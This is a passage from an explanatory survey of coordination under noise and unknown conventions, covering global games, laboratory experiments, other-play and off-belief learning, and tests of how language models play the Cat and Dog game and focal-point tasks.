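An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. In the depot game, both joining is payoff-dominant whenever t is between 0 and 1. Noise instead selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is better for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to take either action. Joining earns ½t + ½(t − 1) = t − ½ on average against such a partner, so it is risk-dominant if t is above one half. Equivalently,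 the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that a player loses more by leaving alone. A player loses t by abandoning a partner who joins and 1 − t by joining without a partner, so joining is risk-dominant if t is larger than 1 − t.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) derives a more general rule for larger groups when the value of a hare is uncertain. As the noise approaches zero, each player should act as if the number of others who hunt stag is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Suppose a stag is worth 10 to each player if everyone joins and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3. With three players, the rule assigns a one-in-three chance that both others join, so hunting stag has an expected value of 3.33 and each player does so. With four players, the chance falls to one in four and the expected value to 2.5, so everyone hunts hare.

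John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, would predict a stag hunt even with four players. They assume that each of the other players independently hunts stag with probability 0.7, so hunting stag is worth 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43. The two approaches always agree for two players but can differ for more, so calling a large team's choice "risk-dominant" is ambiguous.

In games with two actions and the same payoffs for everyone, Morris and Shin show that an agent can reach the same choice without following the whole chain of reasoning to find its cutoff. The agent estimates t from its reading, assumes that the share of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and picks the action with the higher expected payoff.

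The shortcut has limits. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) extends the theory to games with many actions in which each player wants to raise its own action when others raise theirs. Small noise still leaves one outcome, but that outcome may depend on the exact shape of the noise. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) finds that uncertainty about the quality of the readings leads more players to choose an action with a constant payoff, which in the depot game means staying out. Readings that players know to be poor don't have this effect. Designers who can't improve agents' sensors may therefore still help by telling the agents how accurate those sensors are.

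Some differences in payoffs don't start the unravelling. The readings in the depot game are all estimates of the same t, so an agent that gets a bad reading expects its partner to have one too. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a hunt in which each player may independently come across an irresistible hare. Suppose there are four hunters, each with a 1% chance of finding such a hare. The other three all stay with the stag with probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, so a hunter who hasn't found one can stay too, as long as the usual alternative is worth less than 97% of a share of the stag.

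### Public forecasts

Agents can escape the one-half cutoff if they share some information. Suppose a research firm publishes a forecast y of the depot's value, with a standard error of 0.2, and both agents know that both have seen it. Their private readings have a standard error of 0.1. An agent's best estimate of t then gives 80% of the weight to its private reading and 20% to the forecast. But the forecast also affects what its partner is likely to do, so it has far more influence on the agents' choices than on their estimates:

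| Public forecast | Join if the best estimate exceeds | Join if the private reading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

These cutoffs follow from an equation in Morris and Shin's survey. If private readings have standard deviation σ and the forecast has standard deviation τ, the cutoff κ for the best estimate solves

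κ = Φ(√γ (κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

An optimistic forecast can restore the better outcome. If t = 0.3 and the forecast is 0.7, each agent joins more than 99% of the time. A pessimistic forecast can also produce the worse outcome when joining would pay well. If t = 0.7 and the forecast is 0.3, each agent almost always stays out and forgoes a gain of 0.7. Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoff for private readings by 0.31, although as evidence about demand it would offset a drop of only 0.025 in an agent's private reading. Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets seem to overreact to central bankers.

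If private readings are too noisy compared with the forecast, there can again be more than one equilibrium. This happens for some forecasts if γ is above 2π (about 6.28). In the table γ is 3.5, but it rises to 16.7 if the private readings are as rough as the forecast. With a forecast of 0.5, the agents might then join whenever their best estimate exceeds 0.03, or only when it exceeds 0.97. Good public information therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a designer also has to get the agents to expect the better equilibrium. Almost anything that everyone sees may shape these expectations. In *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017), people coordinated on conspicuous public signals unrelated to the payoffs, although private signals weakened this effect.

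The agents could also tell each other their readings. Whether they report honestly depends on what an agent that stays out gains if its partner joins. If it gains nothing or loses slightly, honest reports can lead to the efficient outcome. But if a firm can profit from a depot that its rival builds alone, its agent has a reason to exaggerate demand, and so the rival's agent has grounds to doubt the report.

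### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested these predictions on 345 students in groups of 15. Each student repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky option. The risky option paid an amount Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise, and a higher Y meant that fewer people had to choose it. In some sessions everyone saw Y. In others, each student saw a private reading that could be up to 10 units off. After a little practice almost everyone followed a cutoff, and the researchers recorded the value of Y at which the risky option began to succeed:

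| Safe payment and number of people needed | Efficient cutoff | Predicted with private readings | Observed with private readings | Observed when all saw Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fewer needed | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20, more needed | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50, fewer needed | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50, more needed | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory predicted behaviour well when the safe payment was 20. When it was 50, groups took the risk at values 8 to 11 units lower than predicted, much closer to the efficient cutoff. Public information lowered the cutoff by another 2.45 units on average, a much smaller effect than in the depot example. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), reports that payoff changes moved behaviour in the predicted direction.

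In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino gave pairs of players private readings of the payoffs, with varying accuracy. Theory predicts that play will move towards the risk-dominant cutoff as the readings improve, but it moved towards the efficient one. When asked what they expected their partners to do, players with accurate readings were too optimistic and players with noisy readings were too pessimistic. Players seem to have treated certainty about the payoffs as certainty about what their partners would do.

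People may also learn to cooperate with practice. In *When less information is good enough* (Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown, 2018), groups played 100 rounds of a stag hunt in which the value of the hare kept changing. A successful stag hunt paid 500 and a failed one paid 100, so the theory predicts that players will hunt stag only when a hare is worth less than 300. The groups instead approached the efficient cutoff of 500, whether players saw the hare's exact value or a private reading of it.

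Risk dominance is still a useful guide to where cooperation is fragile. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that when players had different payoffs from one another, the shortcut predicted individual choices better than the full global-game theory.

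Some of the noise may come from the players themselves. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to noise in people's thinking. An agent working with people should estimate their cutoff from what they do instead of assuming one half, which is often too pessimistic.

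### Why the generals ignore the weather

The depot game has only two actions. When agents choose from a continuous range, noise can stop them from using their information at all, as with the two generals who try to meet on a street in peacetime. Morris and Shin place the open-air bar at 0 and the restaurant at 1. The home general stands at x and the visitor at y, and their payoffs are:

| Weather | Home general | Visitor |
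|---|---|---|
| Dry | −(x − y)² − y | −(x − y)² − x |
| Wet | −(x − y)² + y | −(x − y)² + x |

Two generals, one at home and one visiting, each lose a payoff equal to the square of the distance between them. Each also prefers the other to be near the bar in dry weather and near the restaurant in wet weather. Dry and wet days are equally likely. The home general sees the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is wrong with probability e.

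Neither general can change where the other stands, so each goes to the other's average position, and for any e between 0 and 1 they end up at the same spot whatever the weather. With e = 0.01, each response to the other general's plan shrinks the distance between the dry-weather and wet-weather spots by 2%, so the distance halves after about 35 responses. The generals' total payoff averages 0 wherever they end up.

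Now suppose they are a committed team that maximizes the sum of their payoffs. On a dry day the sum is −2(x − y)² − x − y. If the best position is somewhere inside the street, the home general should choose

x_dry = E[y | dry] − ¼,

where x_dry is the home general's dry-weather spot and E[y | dry] is the visitor's average position on a dry day. On a wet day the home general moves ¼ the other way. The visitor shifts by (1 − 2e)/4 in the direction of the forecast, because the forecast is less reliable than seeing the weather. For small e, these shifts push both generals all the way to the ends of the street. If the home general follows the weather and the visitor follows the forecast, the visitor's average position on a dry day is e. The formula then puts the home general at e − ¼, which lies beyond the bar, so the bar is the best available spot. The visitor also does best at the ends of the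 street if e is at most 1/6.

This plan gives a total payoff of 1 − 3e, or 0.97 when e = 0.01. The home general averages 0.48 and the visitor 0.49, compared with 0 each if they ignore the weather. With a much worse forecast, the generals stay away from the ends but still use their information. At e = 0.25, the home general's dry and wet spots are 0.83 apart and the visitor's are 0.67 apart.

The self-interested generals ignore the weather only because neither cares where he is, except to be near the other. Suppose each also slightly prefers the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and this preference is worth c times the length of the street. The ends of the street are then stable if c is at least 2e/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.01, this threshold is only about 0.02, so a slight dislike of getting wet is enough to restore the sensible convention.

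People don't seem to ignore their private information even without such a preference. In a laboratory experiment, Heinemann found that people used private signals in a pure coordination game, even though doing so kept them from coordinating fully.

### How detailed a convention can be

Morris and Shin use the example to explain why many conventions are simpler than they could be. For instance, men could wear jackets to dinner on cool evenings and T-shirts on warm ones, but each guest would have to guess how warm the others thought it was. They cite Shin and Williamson's general result that a convention over a continuous range of actions can depend only on facts that are common knowledge. They suggest that this may also be why a sentence doesn't mean one thing on weekdays and another at weekends. The dress code illustrates the result better, because speakers nearly always agree on what day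 it is.

For self-interested agents, the simplest remedy is to offer fewer choices. Suppose the generals can meet only at points spaced h apart along the street, and they follow the weather and the forecast to its two ends. If one of them moves one point inwards, the expected squared distance changes by h² − 2eh, where e is the chance that the forecast is wrong. The move is worthwhile only if h is less than 2e, so the convention is stable without any orders when the spacing is wider than that. If the forecast is wrong 1% of the time, there can be up to 50 meeting points, including both ends. If it is wrong 10% of the time, there can be only five.

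## Choosing a signal when the partner's convention is unknown

The generals on the street could agree on a convention before they set out, but agents meeting for the first time often can't. An agent with something to report must then choose between a signal that takes little effort to send but may be misread by its partner, and a safe fallback. The fallback is an action that brings a smaller reward than successful signalling but doesn't depend on the partner's convention.

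### When a free signal is too risky

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced the standard example, the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, pay 5 to remove the wall, or bail out and end the game. If the game goes on, Bob either names the animal or bails out. They share all rewards:

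| What happens | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Alice bails out | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses right | 10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses wrong | −10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob bails out | 0.5 |

Let s be the chance that Bob reads the light correctly. If Alice signals and Bob guesses, they earn 10s − 10(1 − s) = 20s − 10 on average. Removing the wall to show him the animal earns a certain 5, so signalling is better only if s is above 0.75. Bob needs less confidence to guess, because once he sees the light it is too late to remove the wall, and his only alternative is to bail out for 0.5. He should guess if s is above 0.525. If s is 0.6, for example, Alice should remove the wall, but if she has already signalled, Bob should guess.

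The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Alice should signal only if the chance of a misreading is smaller than the payoff lost by showing divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong guess. Here the threshold is 5/20, or one quarter.

As in the ferry game, s depends on both the chance q that the partners share a convention and the chance e that the channel flips the signal. If the light never flips a signal, Alice should use it only when q is above 0.75. That threshold rises to 0.81 if the light flips 10% of signals, and to 0.92 if it flips 20%. If it flips 25% or more, Alice should always show the animal, even to a partner who certainly shares her convention.

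When strangers have no reason to prefer either meaning of the light, s = 0.5, so signaling earns at most 0.5, which Bob can get by bailing out. Agents trained by self-play still send signals. Hu and colleagues trained ten such agents separately and then paired them with each other. About half of the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Every agent had scored perfectly with its own copy in training, so that score could not be used to estimate s.

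### Other-play

A designer can avoid this with other-play, a method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, which trains agents not to rely on any choice they could equally well have made the other way round. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only choose at random, which scores 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9, choosing at random among the other nine scores 0.11 on average. Both players pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, and they can coordinate on it because it is the only lever that a stranger can single out. Agents trained together by self-play would never settle on it, because they can learn to pull the same one of the other nine and score 1.

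Other-play finds such choices by using the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels the designer has reshuffled at random. In symbols, other-play looks for the joint policy that maximizes

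E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In the Cat and Dog game, swapping the two animals is a symmetry. A pair that uses "on means cat" scores 10 when the labels stay the same and −10 when φ swaps them for one agent, so its average is 0. Showing the animal scores 5 either way, so other-play selects it.

In Hanabi, a card game in which players hint at each other's cards, the five colours are interchangeable. Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, and the score reached 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their cards they could play or discard. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best of these agents and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

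Other-play has two weaknesses. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance, and some arbitrary conventions don't break any of them. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so reshuffling them doesn't disrupt it, but a partner who hadn't learned it would still misread the hint.

The method does seem to work even when people program it differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* compared 11 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning schedule. In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. However, one team wrote all the versions, so they may differ less than programs from rival firms would. Other-play also assumes that all designers start from the same description of the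 task, whereas Anwar and colleagues study agents whose descriptions differ.

### Reading past moves as random

Off-belief learning, the method for which Hu and colleagues designed the Cat and Dog game, doesn't need a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but plans on the assumption that both will play well from now on. In the Cat and Dog game, the reasoning goes like this:

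1. Bob sees that the light is on. An Alice who moved at random would turn it on equally often for either animal, so he still thinks a cat and a dog equally likely.
2. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5.
3. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal for himself. He doesn't need to know why she removed it, and he names the animal correctly.
4. Alice expects all this. Signalling is worth 0.5 to her, bailing out is worth 1 and showing is worth 5, so she removes the wall.

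It matters that only past moves are treated as random. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random from now on, she would never remove the wall to show him the animal. Even after seeing it, he would name it correctly a third of the time, misname it a third of the time and bail out otherwise. Removing the wall would then lose 4.83 on average, so Alice would bail out instead. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained as best responses to a random partner also bailed out.

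They proved that off-belief learning leads to a single policy, so agents trained separately should end up compatible. (The proof covers games in which players take turns. If they act at the same time, the designer has to put their moves in some order, and the order can affect the result.) The designer can then repeat the process. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* describes level 1 as training to read moves only for their literal content, with each further level free to read more into them. In two-player Hanabi, the scores were:

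| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a program that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents play Hanabi without any conventions. They score about 3 points below the best self-play scores, but they can play with strangers. Higher levels recover most of the loss by adding conventions that follow from the level below instead of from chance events in training.

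### Training with more randomness

Later work found that ordinary training can do as well as these special methods. Many training methods give agents a small bonus, called an entropy bonus, for keeping their choices varied. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues showed in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) that a much larger bonus stops agents from settling on arbitrary conventions.

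Suppose that early in training, Alice by chance turns the light on slightly more often for cats. Bob then gains by guessing "cat" when it is on, which gives Alice a reason to do it more. If the bonus is small, this feedback turns Alice's slight preference into a convention. A large enough bonus pulls the agents back towards random choice more strongly than the feedback pushes them away, so the preference disappears. An action that works without a convention, such as removing the wall, can remain the most likely one. After training, the designer has each agent always take its most likely action.

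Forkel and colleagues proved that, for any team task, training with a large enough bonus always reaches the same joint policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy respects all the task's symmetries. The proof applies to an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient continuously and stores a separate set of choices for every possible history. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training in noisy steps. The researchers withdrew that extension after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still believe it is true.

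Experiments with neural networks agree with the theory. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. The best earlier cross-play score was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

A large bonus can also make agents too unreliable for the safe fallback to work. Forkel and colleagues use a version of Cat and Dog in which Bob gets 1 for bailing out. By their equations, when the bonus weight is 8, even a Bob who has seen the animal names it correctly only about 71% of the time, misnames it 6% of the time, and otherwise bails out. Removing the wall is then worth about 6.8 before its cost. Alice still removes it at a cost of 3, but at a cost of 8 she bails out for 1, although two reliable agents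 could earn 2 by removing it. In the experiments, agents learned to show the animal at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 8. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents hardly learned anything.

All these methods avoid arbitrary conventions, so they help little when a task has no safe fallback and no symmetry to exploit. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes giving agents an extra cue for such cases, based on what both are attending to.

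### Language models in nine small games

Language models can also draw conventions from the wording of the task description. Even if "cat" and "dog" are interchangeable under the rules, they have different meanings in English. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this helps, using text agents, which choose one move at a time, and code agents, which write a program for both roles before play begins. In the instructions, the researchers told the agents to aim for a high score with partners that had been developed independently.

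The code agents came from GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the table below, self-play means that the two halves of one program play together, and cross-play means that programs from different models do:

| Game | What the partners have to do | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Pass on which of two animals is there | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game with levers for animals | 96.3 | 25.5 |
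| The same with permuted signals | As above, but hidden wiring links Alice's buttons to the signals Bob sees | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards, with a single best plan | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal one of two cards, with two equally good plans | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places through a gap that fits one | −11.5 | −21.8 |
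| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet in a rewarded cell | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, though each player sees them numbered differently | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, a pair of programs could have scored 5 by removing the wall, but the programs relied on the light instead and averaged slightly less than 0. This sometimes happened even when the same model wrote both programs. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.2 in self-play but −7.5 with other programs by that model. In Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, programs often did badly even in self-play, so those scores reflect poor plans as well as clashing conventions.

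The text agents had similar trouble. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each played with copies of themselves, and both failed often in seven of the nine games. In Cat and Dog, Grok averaged −0.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5. In the game where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave the light opposite meanings, Gemini wrote that a guaranteed 5 was very safe but chose the light because 10 was better. GPT-5.2, as Bob, never considered bailing out in its written reasoning. Both treated their own reading of the light as evidence of how their partner would read it.

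Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best plan. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed out when they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has around a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B.

### Renaming the signals

Changing the names in a game would not affect an agent that had worked out the game from its payoffs, but it did affect the models Hayler and colleagues tested. They replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", and in another test translated the whole description into German. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the lights had colours. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often, and Qwen bailed out more, especially in German.

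The researchers also told models that their partner was an identical copy. This should let a model use the light safely if it has a settled view of which meaning is natural. But GPT-5.2 mostly turned the light on regardless of the animal, and it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The two small models that had played well also relied more on the light, and did worse.

Code agents often listed the animals and the states of the light, then matched them in order. But some put "on" first, while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and so put "off" first. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

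The names of actions and cards can help partners coordinate when everyone uses them in the same way. Tiny Hanabi Fixed has two equally good plans and a safe fallback worth 8, so other-play would choose the fallback. The programs averaged 9.5 across models because nearly all of them matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. The original Tiny Hanabi should have been easier because it has only one perfect plan, but that plan reverses this matching. Some programs chose the matching with the best payoff while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.5.

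The models also did well with some signals that need no agreed code. In one game, Alice sees whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, then decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so if she jumps, Bob can infer that he should pull the lever. Agents trained with standard methods usually miss this plan and learn to do nothing, but programs written by several models used it. In another game, a player hints at a card in the partner's hand by holding up a similar one. Text agents chose the same hints as people in nearly every case. Such signals are safer than an arbitrary light because a partner can work out their meaning from the task.

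### Newer models

More recent models don't solve the problem reliably. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three of them, playing Alice, removed the wall at different settings for how much to reason before acting:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, most of all Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning also lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 3.2 to 0.9, and the model more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. A stronger model may still coordinate well if it can test its plans first. In one kitchen layout, for example, GPT-6 Astra's independently written programs did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play.

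### Where models find the same focal points

A convention is safe if most partners would choose it, even if it isn't logically unique. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. For example, two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 such questions, which earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

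They measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If mⱼ of n players choose answer j, this is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose 35 of 50 players choose one of four answers and the other 15 split evenly among the rest. Then CI is 0.51, about twice what random choice would give.

When simply told to pick an answer, models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on shared culture and models tended to choose middle options. More reasoning again gave no reliable benefit. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item in a shuffled list.

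Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to people helped more, bringing agreement up to or above the human level on both sets of questions. Asking for the option that stands out most to people made little difference. Models from the same family also agreed with each other more than mixed groups did. The main results come from open models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss. Newer models have overtaken these and may have different strengths and weaknesses.

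Aharon and colleagues are more optimistic about language models than Hayler and colleagues, but their results are compatible. Many of the questions in Aharon and colleagues' study have an answer that stands out, whereas the light in Cat and Dog has two meanings that are easy to justify. Agreement above chance may also be too weak to act on. Suppose a share p of all agents uses "on means cat" and the rest use the opposite. Two agents drawn at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is above 0.75 only if p is above 0.85. An agent that knows which convention is more common can adopt it, and then p only has to be above 0.75. A designer can therefore improve the chance of a match just by surveying likely partners beforehand.

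### Shared written principles

Designers who can't agree on what every signal means may still agree on how their agents should choose signals. Hayler and colleagues call such an agreement a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every designer adds to the agent's instructions, whatever the task. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid a signalling convention if an equivalent one could replace it, and to avoid assigning roles that two identical players could swap. They also had language models write and test many alternatives. The winning text was about a third as long as the handwritten one, and it favours actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner.

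In Cat and Dog, the handwritten principles almost eliminated the problem. When Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played as text agents in all 16 combinations of roles, average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the principles, but every combination scored exactly 5 with them. Examples of good coordination from other games helped much less. The principles also raised code agents' scores in cross-play between models from −0.5 to 4.5.

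The benefits elsewhere were smaller. For text agents playing with copies of themselves, the handwritten principles lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Code agents gained little except in Cat and Dog and in a game where one lever has a slightly higher reward and another is marked by a big red arrow. The automatically written principles did better than the handwritten ones for Grok as a text agent, and modestly improved cross-play between code agents from different models.

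The principles can also make agents too cautious. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where alphabetical order had worked well, cross-play scores between code agents fell from 9.5 to 7.1. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's text agents stopped destroying the bridge but more often got stuck waiting for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. The largest loss came in the ten-round game, where Grok had averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 82.7 when each played with a copy of itself. With the principles, both revealed the right lever in every round and scored exactly 50.

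Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to too little, because a clash of conventions can be catastrophic. That is a sensible default for a single meeting. But if the same partners will meet again, one bad round may be worth accepting to establish a convention they can use afterwards.

Suppose Alice and Bob play n rounds of Cat and Dog with a reliable light. In the first round, Alice signals and Bob guesses, which earns 0 on average. Both can tell from the reward whether Bob understood the signal, and if he didn't, he reverses his reading. Every later round then earns 10, for an average total of 10(n − 1). Showing the animal every time earns 5n, so signalling is better on average if there are more than two rounds. Over ten rounds, it earns an average of 90 instead of 50. A good set of principles would therefore have agents consider how often they expect to meet.

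### Learning the partner's convention

One round is enough only if the evidence is reliable. With noisy evidence, Bob can use Bayes' rule to combine what he sees over several rounds. Suppose he begins by thinking "on means cat" and "on means dog" equally likely. In each round he observes the light and then learns what the animal was, and each such observation is misleading with probability e. An observation that fits "on means cat" has probability 1 − e if that is Alice's convention and e if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds in favour by (1 − e)/e. An observation that doesn't fit divides them by the same amount. If a observations fit and b don't, the odds are

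((1 − e)/e)ᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1.

With e = 0.1, two observations that fit give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of 81/82 ≈ 0.988. With e = 0.3, even four of them give only about 29.6 to 1, or 0.967. Only the difference between a and b matters:

| Fitting minus non-fitting observations | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.927 |
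| 4 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.967 |

Even when Bob knows the convention, noise can make him misread the next signal. If the light flips 10% of signals, then after one fitting observation Bob will read the next signal correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is above 0.75, so Alice can already rely on the light. If the light flips 30% of signals, Bob will never read more than 70% of them correctly, and Alice should keep removing the wall even when both are certain of the convention.

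Bob also has to consider that Alice may send the same signal for both animals. Several of Hayler and colleagues' models turned the light on for either animal. Suppose Alice does this, and the first two animals are cats. With e = 0.1, a Bob who considers only "on means cat" and "on means dog" is 98.8% sure of "on means cat". If he had started with "always on" as a third, equally likely possibility, he would give it and "on means cat" about 50% each. If a dog then appears with the light on, the probability of "always on" rises to 89%. Bob therefore needs to see the signal for both animals before he trusts it.

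Learning can also fail when both partners adapt at once. If Alice reverses her signals after a misunderstanding and Bob reverses his reading of them, they misunderstand each other again. Designers can prevent this by agreeing that the sender keeps its code and the receiver adapts. This rule is itself a convention, but it covers every signalling task, so it is much easier to agree on in advance than the meaning of each signal.

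The ten-round games test whether agents can do this. Programs written by Grok, Gemini and Claude scored a perfect 100 in self-play. That is possible only if Bob guesses right even in the first round, so the programs had started with a built-in code. In cross-play, code agents from different models averaged 25.5 and fell short of the safe 50 in 39% of games, which means that many pairs that clashed never recovered. Two programs that stick to opposite codes score −100, and so do two that both switch codes after every clash.

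The version with permuted signals adds partial observability. Alice presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and Bob sees a square or a circle. A hidden mapping, fixed for the whole game, decides which button produces which shape. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button. Bob only has to learn which lever is right when he sees a square, so neither agent needs to work out the mapping. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok's text agents averaged 82.0 and GPT-5.2's averaged 77.0. Code agents from different models, paired with each other, averaged 51.2, barely more than they would have scored by revealing the lever every time. That is still twice their average without the hidden mapping, perhaps because the mapping stopped them from relying on alphabetical order.

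These tests leave much open. The text agents in the ten-round games met only copies of themselves, and the newer models played mainly the one-round game. In a kitchen layout that requires partners to invent a convention during play, programs written by Claude Opus 5 did much worse in cross-play than in self-play. Off-belief learning can't solve this problem in its current form, because an agent that treats every past move as random ignores the evidence it would need. Another approach is to collect evidence before the agents meet. Hu and colleagues mention work by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) and by Tucker and colleagues (2020), who used small samples of a group's behaviour to steer self-play towards the group's existing convention.

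A designer can also make learning safer by changing the available actions. In Cat and Dog, Alice either uses the light or removes the wall, so a cautious Alice never gives Bob any evidence of what her light means. If she could do both in the same round, Bob would see the light and the animal together, and they would still earn 5. If the light is reliable and Alice keeps the same code, he could then read every later signal correctly. Over ten rounds they would be certain to earn 95, compared with an average of 90 for guessing in the first round and 50 for always removing the wall.

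## Designing messages that survive noise and can be corrected

Channel noise can corrupt messages even between agents that share a convention. The sender can allow for this by including redundant information in each message, or the receiver can ask about a doubtful message. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) calls the sender's precaution implicit repair and the follow-up exchange explicit repair.

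### Repetition

The simplest precaution is to send a message more than once. Suppose the lookout in the ferry game signals three times, fog flips each signal with probability e = 0.1, and the pilot goes by the majority. The pilot misreads the message only if fog flips at least two of the three signals, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

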